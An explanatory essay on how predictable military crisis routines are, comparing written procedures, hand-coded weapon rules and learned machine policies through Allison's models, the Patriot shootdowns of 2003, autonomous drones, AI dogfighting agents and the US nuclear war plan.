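# Written Procedures and Learned Machine Policies as Military Crisis Routines

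## What a crisis routine is, and two meanings of "fixed"

A crisis routine is any pattern of action that an armed force prepares before a crisis and carries out during it with few new decisions. The oldest routines are written down and practiced in drills. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written instruction for what members of an organization should do in a described situation. Rules of engagement are orders that state when and how a force may use its weapons, and a war plan combines many such instructions into one sequence. Newer routines run on computers. Engineers can write if-then instructions into the software of a missile battery, or they can train a machine-learning system on data and simulated experience. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it, may use either kind of software or both.

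Anyone who must rely on or approve such a routine needs to know how well its behavior in a crisis can be predicted. Political scientists have argued about this for written routines since the 1960s. Much of that argument also applies to machines, and some of its mistakes can be repeated when discussing them.

### Why forces prepare their actions in advance

A fleet or an army corps acts through thousands of people who mostly cannot see one another, and they can act together only because each has learned a part beforehand. Forces also need routines because their commanders may be too far away, or have too little time, to direct them. In the Taiwan Straits crisis of 1958, US communications were too poor for Washington to direct its forces, so President Eisenhower delegated some decisions. He kept complete control of nuclear weapons and delegated authority to retaliate against the Chinese mainland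 with conventional weapons only for cases in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had no time to consult him. Finally, armed forces get little realistic practice at war, and drill lets ordinary people perform adequately in situations they have never met.

The political scientist Graham Allison gave the classic account of this arrangement in 1969, and at book length in *Essence of Decision* (1971), as one of three models for explaining the Cuban missile crisis. His organizational-process model treats a government as a loose collection of organizations, each with its own slice of the problem, priorities and SOPs, rather than as one person who weighs options and picks the best. Allison called a bundle of rehearsed SOPs a program, such as fighting an enemy unit or answering an embassy's cable, and an organization's short list of programs for an activity its repertoire. Leaders choose which organization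 will run which program, and where. They can make small changes to a program, but they can seldom rebuild it once it is running, and they cannot use one that nobody has prepared. Allison applied this to China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. Leaders in Beijing made a decision, but platoons following the Chinese army's established routines did the firing, and the leaders had that choice only because China already had a trained army that it could move to Korea. He used the model to predict that what an organization does tomorrow will differ only marginally from what it does today.

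Allison wrote that standard procedures raise average performance over many cases by treating them as alike, but that a critical case, which tends not to have standard features, often gets a slow or unsuitable response. Since a crisis is by definition unusual, this tradeoff looks worst when the stakes are highest.

The model is famous but has held up unevenly. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein reviewed the revised edition of 1999 and argued that it neither explains the missile crisis nor resolves the conceptual problems of the original. The model works better at the tactical level, which is the level that matters for judging a routine, than at the top of the chain of command. Monten and Bennett applied several models of crisis decision-making to the Persian Gulf War of 1991. They found that presidents had the most power in setting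 the agenda and choosing among options, while the cultures of the armed services strongly shaped tactical decisions even in the crisis.

### How a routine can carry a crisis too far

In *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986), the political scientist Jack Levy examined how routines contribute to war. A prepared routine can lead to a war that nobody wanted in several ways, and it helps to consider them separately because leaders would have to intervene at a different point in each.

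A crisis routine can cause trouble when leaders want a limited step but the force has prepared only a large one, or when leaders give an order without knowing how much activity it sets off. Allison's example for both was Russia in 1914. In his account, the Tsar could order only full mobilization or none, and did not understand what full mobilization would trigger. Trouble can also arise when people follow a loose procedure exactly as written. In November 1956 Israeli aircraft attacked the British frigate HMS Crane while Britain was fighting on Israel's side, apparently because permissive rules let pilots fire without establishing whose ship it was.

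A slower path begins years before any crisis. Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, argued that professional militaries favor offensive and preemptive doctrines for organizational reasons, and that such doctrines raise the risk of war even when the officers who favor them prefer peace. He rejected the older claim that soldiers want war because it brings promotions and budgets. As evidence he cited the US naval officers who thought the Civil War had "ruined the navy", and a tally of modern cases in which officers were no more eager to fight than civilians. He left out countries such as Wilhelmine Germany and imperial Japan, where he believed the military had come to accept its own propaganda. The tally was informal, by his own account, and its result depends heavily on excluding the most warlike militaries. Still, on his argument the danger lies in what a force has prepared to do, which can be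 examined in peacetime.

How much of any actual war these paths explain is a separate question. Levy later compared two explanations of the July 1914 crisis, one based on political leaders' interests and constraints and the other on their mismanagement of events. He concluded that war was already likely when the crisis began and that leaders had limited room to maneuver. Rigid plans may well have been among the constraints, but if Levy is right, better-managed routines would probably not have prevented war.

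Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, raised a different objection, to the assumption that military routines always promote escalation. He compared three kinds of warfare that Britain and Germany both wished to limit at the start of the Second World War: submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing of non-military targets, and poison gas. Accidents and unintended incidents occurred in all three. Submarine warfare soon escalated, bombing did so later, and neither side used gas. Legro attributed the difference to military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the best way to fight. Where a kind of warfare fitted the dominant culture, the military played up the enemy's provocation and the advantages of escalating. Where it did not, officers accepted accidents as accidents and held back information that might have inflamed opinion. Three cases from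 one war cannot settle the matter, but they show that whether a routine promotes escalation or restraint has to be established for each force.

### Policy, training and weights

Software adds a kind of routine that nobody wrote down. Suppose a patrol boat carries a device that decides whether to radio a warning to an approaching craft. The device observes the craft's speed *s*, in tens of knots, and its distance *d*, in kilometers. An engineer could write a hand-coded rule into the device's software, an if-then instruction that people can read there: if the craft is closer than two kilometers and faster than 15 knots, send the warning. This rule is a very simple policy, the engineering term for any function that maps what a system observes to what it does.

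A learned policy is one whose behavior comes from training on data or simulated experience. To build one for the patrol boat, the engineer fixes only the form of the calculation. The device multiplies *s* by one weight and *d* by another, adds the results, and sends a warning if the total is above zero. Training sets the weights. Officers label two examples: a craft doing 30 knots at one kilometer deserves a warning, and a craft doing 10 knots at four kilometers does not. The training procedure goes through the examples in turn and leaves the weights unchanged when the device answers correctly. It adds the example's *s* and *d* to their respective weights when the device fails to send a needed warning, and subtracts them when the device sends an unneeded one.

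The weights start at 1 and 1. The fast craft scores 3 + 1 = 4, so the device correctly warns. The slow one scores 1 + 4 = 5, so the device warns needlessly, and the procedure subtracts 1 and 4, leaving weights of 0 and −3. The fast craft now scores −3 and wrongly gets no warning, so the procedure adds 3 and 1, making the weights 3 and −2. The device then gets both examples right, and training stops. If the weights had started at 0 and 0, the same procedure and examples would have produced final weights of 2 and −3. The table compares the two finished policies.

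| Approaching craft | Weights 3 and −2 | Weights 2 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 knots at 1 km (training example) | 9 − 2 = 7, warn | 6 − 3 = 3, warn |
| 10 knots at 4 km (training example) | 3 − 8 = −5, stay silent | 2 − 12 = −10, stay silent |
| 20 knots at 2 km | 6 − 4 = 2, warn | 4 − 6 = −2, stay silent |
| Airliner, 450 knots at 60 km | 135 − 120 = 15, warn | 90 − 180 = −90, stay silent |

Both policies match the officers' labels in every case the officers labeled, but they disagree about an ordinary speedboat. One of them also challenges an airliner 60 kilometers away. The airliner is out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations on which the system was trained. Nobody decided how the device should treat it, and its response came from arithmetic on two boats.

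The learned policies in real weapons and aircraft are usually neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of such sums and can have millions of weights or more. Training often uses a simulator and a score instead of labeled examples, and adjusts the weights toward whatever earned a higher score. At this scale too, people choose the examples or the score, and the resulting weights determine what the system does in all other situations.

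### Repeatable and predictable

People call both SOPs and machine policies "fixed", which can mean either repeatable or predictable. A routine is repeatable if it produces the same action whenever it is given the same situation. It is predictable in a given situation if someone can correctly state beforehand what it will do there. Both patrol-boat devices are perfectly repeatable, since each will treat that airliner the same way every time until someone changes the weights. But an owner who had tested them only on boats would be surprised the first time they responded to the airliner.

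This gap is not peculiar to machine learning. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, charged Allison with overlooking it: his model moves from the premise that organizations use simple rules to the conclusion that their behavior is simple and easy to forecast, and the step fails. Their neatest demonstration is a formula that takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns the next one:

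next *x* = 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

When the formula starts at 0.4 and takes each result as its next input, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, 0.293, 0.766, 0.664, 0.826 and 0.532. The numbers look random and never settle, but the formula involves no chance, so anyone who knows the exact starting value can calculate the tenth number. If someone measures the starting value as 0.41, the first result is 0.895, close to 0.888, but the tenth is 0.831 instead of 0.532. A small error in the starting value can therefore make a prediction badly wrong even when the program is complete and correct.

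Crises are full of slightly mistaken measurements, and a rule can magnify them even without nonlinear mathematics. Bendor and Hammond also discuss tit for tat, a game theory strategy in which a player cooperates at first, then copies whatever the other player did last. For example, two border patrols might both be ordered to hold fire on the first day and afterwards to do what the other side did the day before. They hold fire for four days. On the fifth, patrol A mistakes a backfiring truck for a shot. A fires on the sixth day, while B, which saw A hold its fire on the fifth, does nothing. B fires on the seventh day, A on the eighth, and so on without end, though both patrols are obeying a simple order. If one of them makes a second mistake, the exchange either stops or turns into daily firing by both, depending on which patrol makes it.

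Rules also combine. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, yet the number of possible games is practically infinite. Bendor and Hammond suggest thinking of each piece as an SOP, and a navy has far more than six SOPs. In a large collection of written rules, two may apply to the same event with no way to tell which takes precedence. The written conditions are often vague as well. An observer who knows all the law still cannot say which precedent a judge will follow, and an officer deciding whether an approaching aircraft shows "hostile intent" has similar latitude. Hand-coded software has an advantage here because its conditions must be precise enough for a machine to evaluate, though programmers can still be wrong about which cases will meet them.

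Bendor and Hammond made this argument as a point of logic. They did not show that any particular ministry behaves like their formula, and many routines are as predictable in practice as Allison expected. But they showed that predictability can be assumed only when the rules are linear and deterministic, the environment has no random shocks, and the rules neither combine in complex ways nor generate further rules. Few crises meet these conditions.

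A routine can also vary from case to case and yet be predictable on average. Bendor and Hammond describe an administrator who chooses repeatedly between two methods, shifting toward whatever has just worked and away from whatever has just failed. If one method works 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, and success and failure shift the habit at the same rate, the administrator will use the better method 80 percent of the time in the long run. An observer can predict that proportion without knowing which method the administrator will use on a given morning. Some learned policies are similar because their designers let them choose among actions partly by chance. Whether an average is good enough depends on how often the routine runs. It may be enough for a supply office that handles ten thousand requests a year, but a president who will use a routine once needs to know what it will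 do that time.

### Predictability and understandability

*Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, treats predictability as a matter of degree, in theory a probability. A weapon is predictable to the extent that, within the limits of the task it was designed for, it behaves as expected and brings the intended result. The patrol-boat device is highly predictable among boats like those in its training, but an airliner is outside those limits. To interpret a claim that a system is "95 percent predictable," a reader needs to know what range of situations the figure covers and who chose them.

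Predictability, meaning whether people can anticipate what a system will do, is also different from understandability, meaning whether they can grasp how it works and why it does what it does. Diplomats and engineers had been conflating the two when Arthur Holland Michel wrote *The Black Box, Unlocked* for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, described "significant ambiguity" about what either word means for an intelligent system, and about how anyone could measure or enforce a suitable level of each.

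Predictability and understanding can each exist without the other. A crew that has watched a device handle thousands of fishing boats may forecast its next response very well without knowing how it works. With the border patrols, everyone understands the order completely, but nobody can say whether there will be shooting on a given day, because that depends on who mishears what. Written routines tend to fail in this second way, with people understanding the instructions but not being able to predict the outcome. Learned policies are more prone to leave people predicting behavior they don't understand, which feels safe as long as the situations stay familiar. A related property is readability, which a routine has if a person can learn what it will do by inspecting the routine itself, whether text, code or weights. The word "transparency" tends to blur all of these properties. *Through a Glass,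 Darkly*, a paper on military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as separate dimensions of transparency, so a government that promises "transparent" weapons has not yet promised anything definite.

Holland Michel went further in a later report for UNIDIR on the data that autonomous systems depend on. He argued that these systems will inevitably fail in ways that nobody can foresee in detail, and that they are unique in this respect. The first claim seems sound, but the second is doubtful given what Bendor and Hammond showed about plain rules, although an organization of people does include someone who may notice that an order has stopped making sense. Engineers have long dealt with unforeseeable failures more crudely, by keeping the machinery simple. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019)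 credited the absence of a nuclear catastrophe partly to designers who used conservative techniques and kept software out of the critical functions of nuclear command systems.

Anyone about to rely on a routine therefore needs to know more than whether it is fixed. Can a person read it and tell what it will do? If not, can testers run it through enough situations to make up for that, and do those situations resemble the crisis? Will the routine they tested still be in use next year, after revised orders, staff turnover or a software update? Can someone stop it partway, and what happens to the force if they do? If the adversary does something that appears in no plan or training data, will the routine's response be acceptable to its owners? The answers can be opposite for a written order and a learned policy, so the inquiry has to begin by establishing which one the force is using.

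## Identifying what kind of routine a weapon runs

A modern weapon rarely runs a single routine. One missile battery may use a neural network to sort radar tracks, a hand-coded rule to select the tracks that qualify for a launch, and a crew that works from written rules of engagement. Each part needs a different kind of checking, so the first task is to find out which routines people wrote and which a machine learned through training. Governments drew up the current official weapon categories to settle who picks the target, not to show where a weapon's routines came from.

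### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and much of the debate uses the American definitions in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. Some autonomous weapons are also operator-supervised, meaning they are designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific target group but a model of aircraft is not, so a weapon that searches for any aircraft of that model counts as autonomous.

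The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A hand-coded weapon can therefore be fully autonomous. For example, Israel's Harpy, a drone that long predates the current wave of machine learning, circles over an area and dives on radars whose signals match its stored list. A weapon that relies on a neural network can also be semi-autonomous, as when a pilot picks out a tank on a screen and the network keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred meters. The directive adds requirements for systems "incorporating AI capabilities", mainly that tests must show the AI to be robust and that engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly on new data. But its glossary defines neither AI nor machine learning, and people use "AI" loosely enough to cover hand-coded decision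 rules.

For some missiles, the category depends on a written procedure. "Fire and forget" missiles may lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody is steering them. They still count as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that make it likely that only the intended target is in view when the seeker switches on. If a tired crew skips the procedure, the missile is in effect choosing its own target, even though its software hasn't changed.

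The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", though many people also believe it does, according to the think tank CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which analyzes the 2012 version. It requires designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service reads this as covering broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander can meet the requirement by deciding to switch on a battery that then fires on its own.

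These definitions may change, so it is worth checking that they are still in force. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 with its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. By law, the secretary must tell the defense committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, so legislators' aides can find out sooner than most people.

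Even a prompt revision of the Pentagon's definitions might not help an inspector identify what kind of routine a weapon runs. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favored updating the existing definitions over replacing them. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande wanted a wider definition that would cover both the munition and any software that selects targets and directs force. Their main example is Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield software that combines drone and satellite feeds, friend-or-foe identification and AI analysis of live video. Their definition would still treat coded and learned software alike. An inspector using it would, however, know to check the program that hands over the target, since the learned part may sit there and not in the missile. That part may belong to a commercial supplier. Arms Control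 Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounted that the Pentagon took coercive action in early 2026 against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

### One intercept in three forms

An invented example, with illustrative numbers, helps show the difference between written, coded and learned routines. A battery defends an air base, and its radar measures each track's speed and range. The battery also sends each track four electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a coded reply.

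One track is 24 kilometers away, closing at 295 meters per second, and has answered one of the four queries. It will be overhead in about 80 seconds. It could be a friend with a failing transponder, or an enemy if the single reply came from another aircraft nearby.

Suppose first that the crew works from written rules of engagement with this paragraph:

*Crews may engage an aircraft that approaches the base at high speed, does not identify itself as friendly, and gives reason to believe that an attack is imminent. If time allows, crews will first consult the sector commander.*

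The paragraph leaves unclear whether one answer out of four counts as a failure to identify, and whether 80 seconds is enough time for a call. One lieutenant might call the sector commander while another fired, and an inquiry could find that both had obeyed the paragraph.

An engineer who turns the paragraph into code has to replace each vague phrase with a number:

**If** speed > 300 m/s **and** range < 25 km **and** friendly replies < 2, **then** launch.

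The track meets the conditions on range and replies but is five meters per second too slow, so the battery holds its fire.

For the learned version, engineers take several thousand past tracks that officers have labeled hostile or harmless, and train a formula on them. Training produces these weights:

score = 2 × *v* − 1.5 × *r* − 4 × *f*

Here *v* is the speed in hundreds of meters per second, *r* is the range in tens of kilometers, and *f* is the fraction of queries answered. The battery launches when the score is above 1, the cutoff officers have set. The track scores 5.9 − 3.6 − 1 = 1.3, so the battery launches.

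| Track | Written rules | Coded rule | Learned score, cutoff 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline track: 295 m/s, 24 km, 1 reply of 4 | Depends on the officer | Hold (too slow) | 5.9 − 3.6 − 1 = 1.3, launch |
| Same track at 305 m/s | Depends on the officer | Launch | 6.1 − 3.6 − 1 = 1.5, launch |
| Cruise missile: 250 m/s, 10 km, no replies | Probably launch | Hold (too slow) | 5 − 1.5 − 0 = 3.5, launch |
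| Friendly fighter: 295 m/s, 5 km, 4 replies of 4 | Hold | Hold | 5.9 − 0.75 − 4 = 1.15, launch |

Each condition in the coded rule works as a veto, so a cruise missile at 250 meters per second can fly all the way to the runway without triggering a launch. But anyone who reads the rule and knows how fast cruise missiles fly can find this flaw in a minute.

The learned score catches the cruise missile because it adds up the evidence, so a short range can outweigh a modest speed. For the same reason, it leads the battery to fire on a friendly aircraft that has answered every query. At 295 meters per second and with all four replies, the score is 5.9 − 4 − 1.5*r*, which exceeds the cutoff of 1 at any range under six kilometers. Nobody chose that distance; it follows from the three weights and the cutoff. A few lines of algebra can reveal it only because the formula has three weights rather than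 millions. An airliner on the cruise missile's path at the same speed would also score 3.5, since nothing else enters the formula.

The lieutenants are inconsistent, but they get information that neither machine gets. A sensible officer would act differently after hearing a pilot's voice on the radio or a warning from the tower that a damaged fighter is coming home. The engineers could also combine the forms, for instance with an outer limit that forbids any launch at a track with two or more friendly replies, whatever its score.

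The directive's categories do not distinguish a coded rule from a learned score. With either one, a battery that launches on its own is an autonomous weapon, and a battery that only lights a lamp before an officer selects the track is semi-autonomous. To learn what the battery will do, an examiner has to ask who set each number and how.

### Aegis and Patriot

The coded form of the intercept resembles what the US Navy has used for decades. Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, links radar to missiles and guns, and its crews automate parts of the work with if-then instructions called doctrine statements. The conditions can include a track's speed, range, heading and identity, and the result may be an alert, a label for the track or an engagement. Crews prepare and check the statements before a mission, activate the ones that suit the threat, and switch them off when it passes.

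Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, described the system in his book *Army of None* (2018). Its settings run from manual control up to Auto-Special, in which the ship fires at any track that meets an active statement unless a sailor stops it. A separate key blocks firing at the hardware level. In Auto-Special the ship is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and its routine is about as open to inspection as a machine's can be, because an examiner can ask for the list of active statements and read it.

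Two difficulties remain. Bendor and Hammond's point about combining simple rules applies to a long list of statements, and a statement that depends on a track's identity is only as reliable as the identification.

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defense battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer's classification criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The battery had been waiting for its own communications equipment, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They believed a missile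 was heading for them and fired in self-defense.

On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. By Scharre's account, the crew had only brought the launchers to ready, on an order from its battalion. The battery was in automatic mode, so it launched the missiles.

Machine learning played no part in these deaths. People had written the classification criteria, which would have given the same result for the same inputs every time, but the crews did not know where the criteria failed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Iraq fired few ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare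 error was likely to occur at least once. An examiner can read a hand-coded rule, but that helps only if someone checks the rule against the air traffic the weapon will actually face.

The U.S. Department of Defense also reviews such batteries less strictly. It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack, provided that they target equipment and not people. Aegis and Patriot fit that description. Because the exemption depends on how a force uses the weapon, a battery that replaced its coded classifier with a learned one could apparently remain exempt from senior review, though it would have to pass ordinary testing again. For weapons outside the exemption, a substantial change of algorithm can require a new senior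 review.

A week after the White House ordered the rewrite, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a hasty revision could endanger American and allied troops. He asked what safeguards would remain if the new text sped up fielding or shortened testing. Given Patriot's record, the worry is reasonable even for weapons with no learned parts.

### Learned recognition with a coded firing rule

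Many weapons now called AI weapons combine a learned model with ordinary code. Bondar and Mande report for CSIS that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine. In a typical arrangement, a camera feeds images to a neural network trained on labeled pictures of vehicles and people. The network returns a category and a score, such as "armored vehicle, 0.91". Ordinary code then checks whether armored vehicles are on the list of permitted targets, whether the score is above a threshold such as 0.8, whether the drone is inside its assigned area, and whether it has time left. If every check passes, the drone attacks or asks its operator for permission.

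The code restricts this drone to attacking things that the network labels as armored vehicles. These can include a tractor, which passes every check if the network scores it 0.85. Someone who reads the code could easily miss this and conclude that the drone attacks only armored vehicles.

An attack near Bakhmut in 2024 was probably the first in which fully autonomous drones killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten drones struck a field and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI chose the targets, and that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" inside the area the operators have picked. His confidence seems to come from the choice of area. If everybody in a field is an enemy soldier, poor recognition software could produce the same result. The attack is therefore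 weak evidence about how such drones would behave in a place that also held civilians.

Descriptions of these weapons need careful reading. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. They may mean different things by the two phrases. An examiner learns more by listing the weapon's functions (finding the target, identifying it, choosing when to attack, steering) and recording whether a person, a written rule or a trained network performs each one.

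### Learned air-combat agents

In air combat, engineers have gone further and trained the maneuvering itself. For the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA invited eight teams to build agents that could fly a simulated F-16 in a close-range gun fight. Heron Systems, a small company, won with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which here meant practicing in simulation to earn a higher score. The agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

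The contest favored the agent because it received exact data on its opponent's position, which real sensors do not supply, so an examiner can learn more from how it won than from the win itself. The agent habitually made head-on gun attacks at very close range, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft may collide. No engineer had written that tactic, and an examiner who assumed the agent would fly like a trained pilot would not have predicted it.

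DARPA and the Air Force then moved such agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it with safety pilots on board. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The program made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. In the dogfights, a learned policy chose the maneuvers, with coded safeguards and two safety pilots as backup. The pilots did not need to take over, and nobody fired a live weapon. The flights were strong evidence that learned maneuvering works outside a simulator, but they could not show what the agent would do in an unplanned fight, because the testers had arranged the encounters.

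The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. The first two, General Atomics's YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew in August and October 2025. The Air Force buys the software that flies the mission separately and can move it between airframes. It paired these two with products from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021. An examiner who knows that a squadron flies the YFQ-44A therefore still doesn't know whose software it carries this year, or which of the software's functions were trained. Air Force officials have said that people will decide when these aircraft use weapons. If so, the directive would class an aircraft that maneuvers by learned policy as semi-autonomous, and an Aegis ship running a page of readable rules in Auto-Special as autonomous.

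A planned Autonomous Warfare Command could keep one record of which weapon functions are coded and which are learned. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on September 30, 2026 to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a November 30 memo, the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and the command should begin operating by October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command still needs legislation from Congress. Hegseth wants operators, engineers and entrepreneurs to adapt weapons in fast cycles close to the front, so the record would need constant correction.

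### Limits of target type, area and time

Autonomous weapons are arguably less mysterious than the discussion so far suggests. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants new treaty limits on them, described existing ones in 2021 as highly constrained, and said that forces mostly used them against objects such as incoming missiles, for short periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision. On this view, an autonomous weapon is a fixed routine that does one thing to one kind of object within set limits. The U.S. Department of Defense has made some of these limits a design requirement. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area that its commander intends, or else stop or get further input from an operator.

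In *We Shot the Wrong People*, the former Army Ranger platoon leader Ray Ramos (2026) thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them. He opposes them in close ground combat among civilians. The distinction is sensible, but both Patriot shootdowns in 2003 happened in the sky, which Ramos offers as the easy case, and the air traffic then was cluttered.

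Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that learned components make a difference, because many AI-enabled weapons are black boxes and machine-learning systems adapt in real time and respond to countless features of their surroundings. The claim about real-time adaptation is overstated. Engineers normally freeze a network's weights before they field it, so it reacts to new inputs without changing its policy and remains as repeatable as a doctrine statement. But these systems do respond to countless features, and this weakens the fixed-routine view more than Castellanos-Jankiewicz's brief remarks show.

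Machine learning can weaken some of the limits themselves. It doesn't affect a time limit, which a clock enforces. An area limit depends on the drone's estimate of its position, which may come from a network that matches camera images to a map when jamming blocks satellite navigation. In a weapon with learned recognition, the limit on target type depends entirely on the recognizer. The Harpy's target type is a list of radar signals that an officer can read. For the drone that scored a tractor at 0.85, the target type is whatever the network will score above 0.8, so nobody can write it down.

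So the Red Cross's description can be accurate for a ship's missile defenses and misleading for a drone whose operators describe it in the same words. When a program office reports that a weapon is limited to armored vehicles, in a ten-kilometer square, for 30 minutes, it helps to ask which component enforces each limit. A line of code will enforce the 30 minutes, but the limit to armored vehicles may depend on training photographs and a file of weights, in which case reading the weapon's software will not show what it will accept as an armored vehicle.

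## Reading a written plan: the US nuclear war plan

If people wrote a routine, someone should be able to read it and compare it with what its owners want. The US strategic nuclear war plan, called the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) from 1960 to 2003, is a hard test of that assumption. Officers wrote down every part of it in words, numbers and map coordinates, and presidents had the authority and good reason to read it closely. Yet as far as is publicly known, nobody went through its targets one at a time for about thirty years, until the general in charge of the plan did so and was horrified by what he found.

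Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise. The government had never declassified a SIOP when William Burr wrote *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). Burr works at the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that has spent decades getting records about the plan released. The records are mostly briefings, memoranda and secret official histories, many with passages blacked out.

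### From guidance to strike timing sheets

Until 1960 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, planned its own nuclear strikes, and so did the regional commands in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific. Their plans often included the same targets, and conferences to coordinate them did not work well. In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, ordered a single target list and a single plan. They gave the job to SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, who also led a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff at SAC's headquarters outside Omaha, Nebraska.

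President Eisenhower decided little of the plan's content. In February 1960 he had approved an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets and a requirement of at least a 75 percent chance of getting a weapon to each target. According to figures that Kaysen collected in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a White House memorandum, the average weapon in the first plan, SIOP-62, had a 57 percent chance of arriving. If the chances are independent, two weapons give 1 − 0.43 × 0.43, or about 82 percent, and three give about 92 percent, so two were enough to meet the requirement. The planners instead reached an average of 87 percent, and the plan had 3,423 weapons for 1,077 aiming points, more than three each.

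Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes how the staff built the second version of the plan, SIOP-63, in about eight months. Officers began with an inventory of some 12,000 installations in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. They recorded the strategically important ones on computer tape and gave each a value. A computer grouped neighboring installations into "target islands" and found the smallest number of aiming points needed to do the required damage. The officers then tried assigning a weapon to each aiming point and estimated its effects.

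Next they matched aircraft and missiles to the aiming points. For a bomber, they picked an aiming point from the priority list, studied the defenses around it, drew a route and worked out the chance of arrival. If the chance was too low, they improved the route or tried another aircraft. They sent the details on machine-readable cards to the commands that owned the aircraft, which wrote the full flight plans. A computer then checked for timing conflicts, so that one weapon would not destroy the bomber carrying the next. Every bomber and missile ended up with a strike timing sheet. On Burr's reading of the histories, the SIOP was essentially a stack of these sheets.

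A trained officer could read any sheet and say where the aircraft would go and when, but no sheet showed how many people the plan would kill. The Joint Chiefs calculated this separately in June 1961 for a report on a possible war over Berlin. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports their estimate that the full force would kill 108 million of the 217 million people in the Soviet Union and another 104 million people in China.

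### Kistiakowsky's inspection and Kennedy's briefing

Eisenhower sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to inspect the work in 1960, before the plan took effect. Kistiakowsky concluded that Power's staff had followed its directives, but he doubted the directives themselves. He thought the damage criteria might produce overkill, meaning far more destruction than the purpose required. He also questioned why forces that needed hours to get ready had to join the first strike when the forces already on alert would do such extensive damage alone.

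The SIOP would have passed an audit of whether the planners had followed their instructions. Kistiakowsky objected to the plan that resulted from following them, but at first his objections changed little. In February 1961, Power told the Joint Chiefs that the existing guidance was adequate for the next plan too.

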